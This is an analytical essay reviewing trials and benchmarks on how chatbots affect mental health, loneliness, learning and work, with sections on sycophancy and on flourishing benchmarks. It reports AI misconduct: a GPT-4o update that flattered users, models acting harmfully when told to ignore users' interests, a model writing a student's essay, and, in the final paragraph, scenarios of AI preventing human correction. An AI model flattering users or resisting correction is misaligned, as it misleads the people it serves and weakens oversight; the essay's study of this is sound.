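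Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports average reductions of 51% in symptoms of depression, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns related to eating disorders. These percentages compare users with how they were at the start. People who join a trial when they feel terrible often feel better a month later anyway, so comparing users with people on the waiting list is a better guide to the chatbot's effect. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an appraisal of the trial, gives both groups' results on the PHQ-9, a 27-point depression questionnaire. After four weeks, scores had fallen by 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 on the waiting list. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.93 and 4.22, so the waiting-list group had improved more than half as much as the Therabot group.

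That leaves about 3.7 points for Therabot. Clinicians usually consider a five-point fall meaningful, but that threshold applies to one patient's change over time, not to a difference between groups. The difference in anxiety between the groups was large at four weeks (*d* = 0.84).

Even a gap this large doesn't show that Therabot's therapy caused it. Everyone knew which group they were in. Users received six hours of attention on average and had reason to expect improvement, while those waiting for access may have put off helping themselves because they knew help was coming. About 27% of participants were also receiving other treatment. Staff also read Therabot's messages after it sent them. According to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, they stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal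 thoughts, and 13 times to correct replies such as medical advice. The trial therefore didn't test an unsupervised app, which the Dartmouth researchers warn could be dangerous to people in a crisis.

Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list is still useful. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that only about 23% of people with depression in rich countries, and 8% in poorer ones, get even minimally adequate treatment. For most of the others, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no treatment, so a waiting list is the relevant comparison. But it doesn't show whether they need a chatbot designed for therapy or could use any chatbot.

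Kuta and colleagues divided 147 adults, none of them in psychiatric treatment, among an app that delivers a structured form of talking therapy, ordinary ChatGPT, and no intervention. The ChatGPT group had nine conversations over three weeks about whatever was bothering them. Compared with no intervention, the therapy app lowered scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, by 0.47 standard deviations, and ChatGPT lowered them by 0.44. Neither had a clear effect on anxiety, general wellbeing or a second depression questionnaire, so even the effect on depression is a little uncertain. The trial was also a pilot, too small to detect a modest difference between the two chatbots, and only 39% of the therapy group finished all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group.

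Woebot, an older chatbot that followed a script, also beat written information by about 0.44 in a two-week trial with students, one of 14 studies in *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*. The samples differ too much for the similar results to prove anything. But if three such different programs help about equally, perhaps much of the benefit comes from stopping several times a week to put one's troubles into words.

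The hardest comparison for AI is with a human professional. In Stockholm, Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, assigned 263 people to a nine-week online course or a waiting list. Most of those on the course received weekly comments on their homework, written by either a therapist or an OpenAI model. To separate the effect of the comments from the effect of people's beliefs about who wrote them, the researchers told half of those who received comments the wrong author. They had ethical approval and had warned participants that they might be deceived.

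The course worked very well, with an effect size of *d* = 1.23 compared with the waiting list. Patients had expected human comments to be more useful, but neither the actual nor the supposed author of the comments detectably affected their symptoms. A psychologist checked every AI comment before it was sent and changed none of them.

Hlynsson and colleagues could not establish that AI is nearly as good as a therapist. They had planned to recruit 480 people but stopped early. They had decided to tolerate a gap of 3.32 points on a 68-point scale of social anxiety, and their results are compatible with a gap of 3.62 points in one direction or 5.91 in the other. The AI also had a small part in the treatment, because people had written the course, which was already proven. If later trials confirm the result, AI will save therapists time. They spend about 20 minutes a week on each patient's comments,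 and could treat more patients if they only had to check them.

### Advice for everybody else

Most people who tell a chatbot about their problems are not patients and do not use a therapy app. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied this more typical case in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, using a representative sample of 2,302 British adults. Most talked to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about hobbies.

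Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had asked for personal advice said they had followed it. The figure stayed above 60% when the problem was serious or the advice had large consequences. Yet their wellbeing was no better than that of the people who had talked about hobbies. Right after the conversation it was slightly worse, by 0.09 on the researchers' scale, perhaps because hobbies are more cheerful to talk about than personal problems. People who followed advice reported feeling better than people who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Those who followed it may simply have been ready to change something.

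Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether either conversation was better than none. It also relied on people's own reports of what they had done, and it tested only one 20-minute session. A month of use might do more good or more harm.

The advice was mostly sensible, which is somewhat reassuring. Reviewers judged 0.09% of the model's messages potentially harmful, and a filter blocked these before anyone saw them. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one. People also seem to use some judgement. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly. But three in four is a high rate for following a stranger's advice, and if a later model gave worse advice, many people would presumably follow that too.

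### Loneliness

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues have the most encouraging results on loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), they report that talking to a companion chatbot, a program that plays the part of a friend, reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another of their studies, using a companion daily for a week reduced people's loneliness throughout. The main reason seems to be that users felt heard.

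*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer trial with a gloomier reputation, run by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. All nine resulting groups used ChatGPT, so the trial had no comparison group that went without it.

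Over the month, the average participant became very slightly less lonely and saw slightly less of other people. Each change was about 0.02 points, on scales of three and five points. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so it is impossible to tell whether ChatGPT caused the changes. The researchers mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

People who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they were at the start. This result made headlines, but the researchers did not randomly assign how long each person used ChatGPT. A woman whose friend moves away in the second week may become lonelier and then talk to ChatGPT more, and the data would look the same as if ChatGPT had made her lonely. Use ranged from one minute a day to almost 28, and the few heavy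 users probably differed from the rest in many ways.

The findings based on random assignment are less dramatic. Participants assigned a chatbot with a voice were 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than those who typed, and those assigned personal topics were 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own. Even these findings are less secure than they look, because Fang and colleagues compared people who had spent equal time with the chatbot, and the voices had made people talk for longer. Once a comparison adjusts for something the treatment changed, it is no longer purely random.

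De Freitas and Fang hardly contradict each other. De Freitas's participants used a chatbot designed to be a caring companion, mostly for minutes or days, and the researchers compared some of them with people who had no company. Fang's participants used a general assistant for a month, and the researchers compared one version of it with another. A chatbot could easily relieve someone's loneliness for an evening without changing their social life.

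That is more or less what happened in a trial about twice the size of Fang's. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and tracked both their short-term feelings and their long-term health. The researchers had found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship, and they made the model warmer or colder by adding or subtracting it. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the user, while the cold ones were formal and distant.

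At first people found the warm versions more engaging, by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones. Warm versions also improved people's mood more during a conversation, by about 2.5 points, but this benefit shrank too. After a month, the estimated effect of warmth on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way, so the trial would probably have detected even quite a small effect.

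Warm versions, by contrast, increased attachment. People who used them were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points, and keener to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues use a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Using a warm version raised that share by about four percentage points, or one extra person for every 23 users. Being in this group does not mean that a person is addicted, since they could qualify by feeling slightly sadder each week about losing a chatbot that had become slightly duller. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants knew the study was ending.

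The zero result also only compares warm chatbots with cold ones, so it doesn't show whether both were better than no chatbot. And most participants would not have chosen to discuss their feelings with a machine on a schedule. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which draws partly on the trial by OpenAI and MIT, concludes that people do better with an AI's emotional support only if they chose it, although receiving it shifts their preferences whether or not they chose it. A lonely person who seeks out a companion app might therefore gain more than the average volunteer in these trials, but may also be at more risk of depending on it.

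### Learning

Pupils' feelings about a chatbot are a poor guide to what they have learned from it. Trials in education have the advantage that researchers can take the chatbot away and set a test. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, describes the most instructive trial, which took place in a Turkish secondary school in autumn 2023.

Nearly a thousand pupils took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each, the teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised on a set of problems, and then they sat a test without books or computers. The classes differed only in what pupils could use during practice. Some had their textbook and notes, others had a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third group had the same model with extra instructions that teachers had helped to write. The instructions included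 the right answer to each problem and the mistakes pupils often make, and told the model to offer hints without giving the answer away.

In practice sessions, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than pupils with textbooks, and pupils with the version that gave hints scored 127% higher. In the test, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the textbook group, and those who had used the hinting version scored about the same as that group.

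Suppose that pupils with textbooks scored 30 out of 100 in both practice and the test. By these percentages, pupils with the ordinary chatbot would score about 44 in practice and 25 in the test, and those with the hinting version would score about 68 and 30. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would wrongly conclude that both chatbots had helped pupils learn more.

The likely explanation is that pupils with the ordinary chatbot asked it for answers and copied them, so they did less of the thinking the practice was meant to exercise. Yet they did not think they had learned less than the others. Their impressions would have been misleading, much as the first pleasant conversations were in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

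Many people overstate the trial's results when they cite it as proof that a well-designed tutor solves the problem. The version that gave hints prevented the harm but did not raise test scores, even though its users had done more than twice as well in practice. Bastani and colleagues also changed two things at once. Besides giving hints, the second version had the right answers, while the ordinary one got the problems right only about half the time. Some pupils may have done badly in the test because they had studied mistakes. The trial took place in one school, and its sessions covered a small part of the year's mathematics.

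Elsewhere, pupils have learned more with AI. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), by Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank, reports on an after-school programme in Nigeria in which secondary pupils practised English with Microsoft Copilot twice a week for six weeks, guided by a teacher. They finished 0.23 standard deviations ahead of the comparison group in English and 0.31 ahead on the whole assessment, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI. The World Bank has likened this to almost two years of typical schooling, but that figure reflects how little pupils learn in a typical year as much as it reflects the chatbot's effect. The comparison group had no after-school programme, so part of the gain, perhaps most of it, could have come from some 18 extra hours of supervised English.

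*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) used a much tougher comparison. In a Harvard physics course, 194 students learned one topic at home from an AI tutor and another in a class where they solved problems together with expert teachers. Each student did both, so differences between students can't explain the result. The typical student learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. The instructors had written the solutions beforehand and told the tutor to go through them one step at a time. But the experiment covered only two lessons, and the students took the tests immediately afterwards, so we don't know whether they remembered the physics a month later. Harvard students may also be unusually good at learning alone.

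At Harvard and in Nigeria, people had planned how students would use the AI. In Turkey, the pupils with the ordinary chatbot decided for themselves how to use it, and they did worse as a result. Most pupils use AI at home without that guidance, so the ordinary chatbot is the more realistic test of what is happening now. The version that gave hints is a better test of what schools could do.

### Rare and serious harms

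None of these trials reported a catastrophe, but there are reasons to think they wouldn't have even if AI can cause one. The researchers monitored their participants, and several teams excluded the people most at risk. Hlynsson and colleagues, for example, excluded anyone with a significant risk of suicide. Trials are also too small to find rare events. If none of 2,000 participants suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 2,000, or 0.15%. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by late 2025, and 0.15% of them is 1.2 million people.

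Evidence about the worst outcomes comes mostly from individual cases. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT drew him away from his family and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. A year earlier, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot was to blame.

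Other people have come out of weeks of conversation with a chatbot convinced that they had made a great discovery or had a special mission. Journalists sometimes call this "AI psychosis", although it is not a recognised diagnosis. Training could contribute to it, because developers train chatbots partly on users' approval, and users tend to approve of agreement. *Tailored to you* cites research in which several language models gave more sycophantic advice than members of the public did. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it flatter people and validate their doubts and impulses. A sycophantic chatbot may help someone develop a theory of physics that a friend would eventually tell them makes no sense.

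Nobody has a good estimate of how often chatbots cause such episodes. The most useful figures come from OpenAI's analysis of its own users, published in October 2025. In a given week, about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed heavily attached to ChatGPT. With 800 million users, that is about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups.

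These numbers measure how many people in serious trouble talk to ChatGPT, not how many it has harmed. Psychosis and suicidal thoughts were common before chatbots existed. People experiencing them late at night may have nobody else to talk to, and the conversation may have helped some of them. OpenAI also did the analysis itself, and such conversations are hard to identify reliably. To learn whether chatbots increase the number of people with these problems, researchers would need to compare similar people who do and don't use them, or track rates of illness as use spreads.

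In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, roughly 6% to 8% of participants got noticeably worse on standard questionnaires for depression and anxiety within two to three weeks. The rate was about the same among people who had discussed their troubles with GPT-4o and people who had discussed their hobbies with it, so its advice was probably not the cause. This shows how misleading it can be to look only at people who got worse, since their conversations with GPT-4o might have seemed the obvious cause. The lawsuits involve months of intense use by vulnerable teenagers, which no ethical trial could reproduce. They establish that a chatbot can fail badly when someone is in danger, whatever a court may decide about liability.

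### A review of 768 studies

Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026) conducted a systematic review, *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, deciding in advance how to search for studies and which to include. Of the 768 studies they found on human wellbeing, 44% presented AI's effects as mainly positive and 46% as mainly negative.

The reviewers recorded the balance of good and bad effects described in each study, so this apparent draw between optimists and pessimists doesn't measure what AI does to people. Of the studies, 54% were conceptual, with arguments about AI's effects but no data collection, and only 28% were quantitative. An essay that predicts mass unemployment counts as much as a trial with 2,000 participants. The main searches also stopped at the end of 2024, before the largest chatbot trials had appeared.

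Studies were most often positive about income (55%) and health (51%), and most often negative about existential risk (65%) and inequality (57%). On how people feel about their own lives, 46% were positive and 41% negative. Luna Carmeno and colleagues suggest that this slight lean towards optimism arises because many of those studies test tools built to make people feel better. Trials of therapy chatbots have the same bias, since researchers tend to test carefully made products, while most people use whatever is on their phones.

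### From one person to a whole society

A trial can isolate a cause because it changes one person's life and leaves everyone else's alone, but for the same reason it can't predict what happens when everyone changes at once. When a man in a four-week trial talks to a chatbot each evening, his friends are still there when it ends. If his friends all have chatbots too, some of them may have stopped calling him. Comparing participants' questionnaires wouldn't reveal this, because people in the comparison group would have lost the same calls.

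Similar problems arise in education and at work. A pupil who gets better marks with an AI tutor may win a university place, but giving every pupil the tutor would not create more places, although they might all learn more physics, which would be worthwhile. Many of AI's effects will also reach people through employers, prices and politics, whether or not they use a chatbot.

To study AI's effects on a whole society, researchers have to compare countries, which they can't randomly assign to use more or less AI. Luna Carmeno and colleagues describe a study of 137 countries by Zhao and colleagues (2024), which found that people in countries that used more AI were less satisfied with their lives and expected less of the future. The suggested reason is anxiety about jobs, income and privacy. That may be right, but countries that adopt AI quickly differ from others in many ways, any of which could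 affect how people feel.

The trials are also too short to catch slow changes. Four weeks is long for this research, but friendships and education take much longer to develop. Most of the questionnaires measure mood and symptoms, so they would miss a gradual loss of purpose or skill in someone who felt fine.

Later systems will also differ from the ones in these trials. Luettgau, Fang and Kuta and their colleagues all tested GPT-4o, and Kirk and colleagues tested a weaker model. Both are far behind the systems of late 2026. More capable models may not be better for people in every way. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models from 2023 to 2025 and found that they had become steadily more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. The typical 2025 model was over halfway from neutral to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment in their trial.

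The Turkish result could be better or worse with a newer chatbot. An ordinary 2026 chatbot would get nearly all of the school's mathematics problems right, so pupils would no longer learn its mistakes. But they would also have less reason to check its answers, and when half the answers were wrong, checking them was some of the only mathematics the pupils still did.

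## What careful integration would require

The two chatbots in the Turkish school ran on the same model, but only one lowered pupils' test scores. Optimists conclude from results like this that AI's effect on wellbeing depends largely on how people build and use it. Careful integration means bringing AI into work, care, education and government in ways designed and tested to leave people better off. It would require different choices from the companies that train models, the employers and users who decide which tasks to give them, and the governments that decide who shares the gains and who pays for the damage.

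### Learning to please

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company turns a raw language model into an assistant. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal answers, then uses reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of "reward signals" scores them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts.

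Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is about to put his savings into a business that will almost certainly fail. A frank answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for user approval, and a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If quality counts for 80% of the total and approval for 20%, the frank answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If they count equally, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though nobody at the company asked for that and training still rewards quality.

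Something similar seems to have happened with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Among other changes, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users can also favour answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Nobody outside the company can separate the effect of the buttons from that of the other changes.

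The new version of the model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small number of users also tried it in an A/B test, which compared their reactions with other users', and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead and finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

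The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured user approval, much as the new reward signal did. A bigger test of the same kind would only have made OpenAI more confident in its mistake. The company has since promised to consider blocking a release over problems with a model's personality, even when the metrics look good.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that fixing one bad signal won't be enough. Raters usually judge answers one at a time, but the consequences of personal advice may take weeks to appear. In the paper's example, a user keeps asking what a love interest's silence means. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer on any given evening, but weeks of it could keep the user from facing the truth. When the outcome does arrive, it is hard to tell which of many answers led to it. Companies therefore train on what they can measure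 immediately, and the pressure to keep customers using the product encourages this too.

Anderson and colleagues propose that every provider offer at least one optional mode trained for long-term wellbeing. The simplest method would score each answer for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone live with uncertainty. A second model could also learn to predict from half a conversation how things will turn out. The most demanding method would ask people days or weeks later and favour the conversations that left them with less regret. Anderson and colleagues haven't trained such a model to show that it works. The simplest method could repeat the GPT-4o mistake unless someone first checks that the chosen features do lead to better lives.

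### Scoring models on flourishing

In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well existing models support flourishing. They put 1,229 questions to 28 models in a project directed by Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and other faith groups. Their Flourishing AI Benchmark covers character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. More than three quarters of the questions have a right answer, and many come from existing tests in subjects such as anatomy and philosophy. The rest ask for advice, and language models acting as experts grade the replies. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 72 out of 100. No model reached 90, the somewhat arbitrary level the researchers chose to indicate strong support for flourishing.

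The grades for advice are suspiciously close. Llama 3.2 1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, scored 88 for its health advice, against 92 for o3, and it beat o3 on happiness advice by 58 to 56. Yet it answered only 23% of the factual health questions correctly, while o3 answered 78%. The graders seem to have rewarded answers that sounded caring and sensible, much as users had done with their thumbs-up ratings. It is also possible, but seems less likely, that a tiny model that knows little medicine gives nearly as good advice as o3.

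HumaneBench tests whether a model still protects users' well-being when told not to. Rumage (2025) describes its maker, Building Humane Technology, as a public benefit corporation founded in 2024. Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being* reports that the benchmark presents 800 realistic situations, such as a teenager worried about her body, and scores qualities including honesty, safety and respect for the user's attention. All 15 models behaved acceptably under normal conditions. After a simple instruction to ignore people's interests, two thirds began to act harmfully, and ForkLog reports that only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 continued to behave as before. This matters even though the models were following instructions, because a business that builds a companion app on another company's model can write such an instruction without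 its users ever seeing it.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) combines criteria from 26 benchmarks, including the previous two, into 809 tests. In each, one language model plays a teenager or an adult in a six-turn conversation with the model under test, and another judges the transcript. In 48,540 conversations, ten recent models did the helpful thing 69% of the time but avoided the harmful thing only 53% of the time. The models varied much more in avoiding harm, from 30% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 68% for GPT-5.6 Terra, than in helpfulness, which ranged from 59% to 75%. The lowest scores were for learning, where models avoided harmful behaviour, such as doing a student's work for her, in only 16% of conversations.

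Nineteen human experts reviewed a sample of this work. On four tests that several experts rated, the automated judge's ratings matched the majority's 83% of the time. The experts agreed with one another 44% to 73% of the time, depending on the test, and least often on whether a model had taught someone step by step. The alarming scores for learning may therefore be among the less reliable.

These tests score behaviour that experts expect to help or harm people. They don't measure effects on real people's lives, and the experts' expectations can be wrong. For example, models lose marks on ImpactBench for using pet names, but Kirk and colleagues found that warmth increased attachment without detectably changing wellbeing, so a bad mark for pet names may not predict unhappiness.

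Specialists can at least make test situations more realistic. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a benchmark with 300 role plays about suicide, designed by 50 licensed clinicians. Models generally handled explicit risk better than ambiguous risk. They did worse in a companion test on eating disorders, where someone may describe an illness as discipline or fitness.

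Any such measure can be gamed once a company trains on it. Hilliard and colleagues give extra credit when an answer about one part of life also supports another, so a model could raise its score by ending every answer about pensions with a suggestion to talk to the family. Asking people how their lives are going would be harder to game, but a chatbot could still improve the answers by persuading people to expect less. People can also be wrong about what AI has done for them, as the Turkish pupils were. In MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026), 79% of 1,025 Americans reported that AI had influenced their lives for the better, which is encouraging but is still a measure of approval.

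Anderson and colleagues reply that companies already optimise for a poor measure, and that nobody checks its long-term effects on people. They would use follow-up surveys only for testing at first, and train models on them once the surveys had proved valid. They would also set firm limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement, so that a model couldn't offset either with high scores elsewhere. Their proposal is more convincing for testing than for training. Even a crude test for sycophancy might have stopped the GPT-4o update, provided OpenAI had not also trained the model to pass it.

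### Who decides what flourishing is

Gloo's benchmark builds on a framework from Harvard's Human Flourishing Program that has no separate category for faith. Tyler VanderWeele, the program's director, treats religious community as a route to flourishing rather than one of its main components. Gloo added faith as a category, and o3 scored only 43 on it. Without that category, o3's overall score would rise from 72 to about 78. A believer may consider the lower score more accurate, while an atheist may think the benchmark penalises a model for lacking something nobody needs.

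The disagreement matters more when a company uses such a score to shape a product. A developer that trains its chatbot to improve people has to decide what counts as improvement, and could then nudge hundreds of millions of users towards the same idea of a good life. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, argue that AI should actively support flourishing. They accept that this could become paternalism and think the answer is consent. A chatbot that nags a woman to drink less serves her own considered wishes if she asked it to hold her to that goal, but imposes on her if the company decided by itself that she drinks too much.

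Anderson and colleagues suggest letting users choose between a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks with them and a "coach" that challenges them. The coach would give reasons for disagreeing, and the user could always overrule it. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion from its own mistake, writing in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users.

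But consent works worst for the people who most need protection. A man whose chatbot has convinced him that he has a special mission is unlikely to choose the coach or listen to it. Children can't consent the way adults can, and many people never change a default setting. Anderson and colleagues admit that defaults and labels would still steer users.

However, training on approval also assumes that people are best served by whatever they like at the time, and users did not choose that assumption. The paternalism objection is a good reason to let people see and change what a model is trained to do, but a weaker reason to keep the present objective.

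VanderWeele and Teubner (2026), in *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, would go much further than an optional coach. They think companies should stop developing most or all chatbots that act as friends or partners, because these probably make people less able and less willing to form human relationships, even if they relieve loneliness for a while. They also call for long-term studies to test this, since the trials so far are too short to confirm or rule out the harm. A ban now would take away the widower's pleasant evenings to prevent a harm that has only been predicted.

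VanderWeele and Teubner also recommend benchmarks of flourishing and cite Gloo's. VanderWeele discloses that he has received consulting fees from Gloo, which shares revenue with Harvard under a licence.

### Adding to people or replacing them

VanderWeele and Teubner argue that many of AI's benefits are instrumental, meaning they help people get something else, while many of its threats concern things that are good in themselves, such as reasoning, creativity and friendship. A user who asks an AI for a poem may get a better one than she could write, but she misses the satisfaction of writing it. The contrast is too simple, because their own framework counts health as an end in itself, and AI may help to cure people. But the argument is stronger for chatbots, their main subject, because people can use them in place of their own thinking. Unlike booking a train, which most people do only to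 get somewhere, thinking is part of a good life as well as a way to get things done.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues give examples of AI going from helping a person to doing the work for them within a single conversation. In one, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the entire essay and called it "ready to paste in". It later followed one rule of academic honesty by refusing to invent citations, but it had already done all of the student's thinking.

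In another conversation, GPT-5.6 Terra helped a user compare two jobs until the user demanded a definite answer, then told the user to turn one down. The researchers count this as a failure too, though an adult who asks for a straight answer might be glad to get one. The essay is a clearer case because the student was supposed to learn from writing it. Younger users may be more exposed to this problem. Models avoided harm slightly more often with simulated teenagers than with adults, but on one test they were 27 percentage points less likely to suggest small steps the teenagers could try alone.

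The economist Erik Brynjolfsson applied the distinction to the whole economy in *The Turing Trap* (2022). The title refers to Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if people can't tell it from a human. AI that augments people lets them do things they couldn't do before. They remain necessary, so they can bargain for a share of what they help to produce. They lose that bargaining power when AI imitates them, because they become easier to replace. He also thinks augmentation has more to offer in the long run. If the ancient Greeks had automated all the work they did, he argues, they would have had plenty of leisure and clay pots, but no vaccines or aeroplanes.

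The "trap" is that businesses may prefer to replace workers even when augmenting them would create more value. Suppose an accountant brings her firm $100,000 a year and earns $60,000, leaving a profit of $40,000. Software that replaces her costs $50,000 a year, so the firm's profit rises to $50,000, while she has to take another job at $45,000. A different program costs $20,000 a year and makes her work worth $135,000, but she is then valuable enough to negotiate a salary of $70,000, so the firm makes $45,000. The firm makes $5,000 more by replacing her, even though it and the accountant together would lose $5,000 a year from the replacement and gain $15,000 from the program that helps her.

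Taxes can push firms the same way. Brynjolfsson points out that the United States taxes wages more heavily than capital, so a company saves tax by replacing workers with machines. He would at least remove that advantage. He also blames engineers, who like to aim for human-level performance because it is a clear target.

The same program can augment some people and replace others. Software that lets one accountant do the work of five, for example, may replace four of her colleagues. If accounts become so cheap that customers want five times as many, all five could keep their jobs. Augmentation also protects workers only while machines can't do the work without them, and Amodei expects that to end eventually. Following Brynjolfsson's advice could still help people keep their bargaining power for longer, but it can't guarantee that they will always have it.

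### Sharing the gains and paying for the harm

If AI does replace people, someone could compensate them out of the proceeds. In the accountant's case, even taxing away the firm's whole $10,000 gain would leave her $5,000 short. But if the software that replaces her cost only $5,000 a year, the firm would gain $55,000, more than three times her loss. Better AI would make it easier to compensate people, but it would also leave more of them dependent on others choosing to do so. One of the worries behind gradual disempowerment is that they might not keep enough political influence to insist on it.

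*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that widespread replacement of workers would call for policies such as a wealth tax and a universal basic income, partly so that people could still afford what AI produces. The Human Flourishing Program's *An Encyclical on AI* describes Pope Leo XIV's view that automation must protect employment, retraining and workers' participation, because work helps people to mature and gives them dignity. A basic income would replace an accountant's salary but not her colleagues or her sense of being useful. Retraining would help her only if there were still jobs to retrain for.

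Courts help decide who pays when AI causes harm. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed the lawsuit against Character.AI over Sewell Setzer's death to go ahead, and accepted that the family could treat the chatbot app as a product with a defective design. Character.AI later settled. The European Union's new product liability directive explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products put on sale after 9 December 2026. The threat of damages gives companies a reason to prevent serious injuries. It does much less to prevent slow harms, because a student who has gradually stopped thinking for herself would find it hard to prove what she had lost or which product caused the loss.

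If only one company trains its chatbot to disagree with people, or to send them back to their friends, it may lose users to a more flattering rival. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained that its successor was cold. O'Neill and colleagues think that competition, profit and speed pull AI companies away from safety, and that technical work on alignment can't fix this. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by Joe Edelman and colleagues, makes a related argument. A model that faithfully serves a company will not serve the public if the company's goals conflict with the public's, so they want to align AI and institutions together, using fuller accounts of what people value than their clicks and purchases. This is still a research programme, and it has no results yet.

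The competitive pressure doesn't seem overwhelming yet. The four models that did best at helping people in ImpactBench came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both compete well for customers. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues publish their results as "nutrition labels", hoping that parents, schools and regulators will use them to choose between products. But a label helps only people who want the healthier product. A rule that applies to every company removes the advantage of selling a less healthy one, at least within one country.

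Some rules are already in force. California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children every three hours to take a break. It also lets people sue if a violation injures them. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. Its internet regulator had published a draft in December 2025 that prohibited companies from designing such services to replace human contact or make users dependent, and required a person to take over when a user spoke of suicide. The draft also required training data that reflected "core socialist values", the kind of requirement that critics of paternalism fear when a government decides what is good for people.

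Time limits are easy to enforce, but they may miss much of the problem, because a chatbot can flatter someone in the first minute. The Chinese draft required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, far longer than anyone in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged in a day.

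## The case that AI could end or permanently disempower humanity

When GPT-4o began to flatter its users, OpenAI restored the old version within days. The model did nothing to prevent this, and little depended on the new version. In the two main arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, people could lose the power to reverse such decisions. In one, a capable AI system stops them from correcting it. In the other, every system does what its owner asks, but people hand over so much of the economy and the state to AI that they have too little influence left to take it back.

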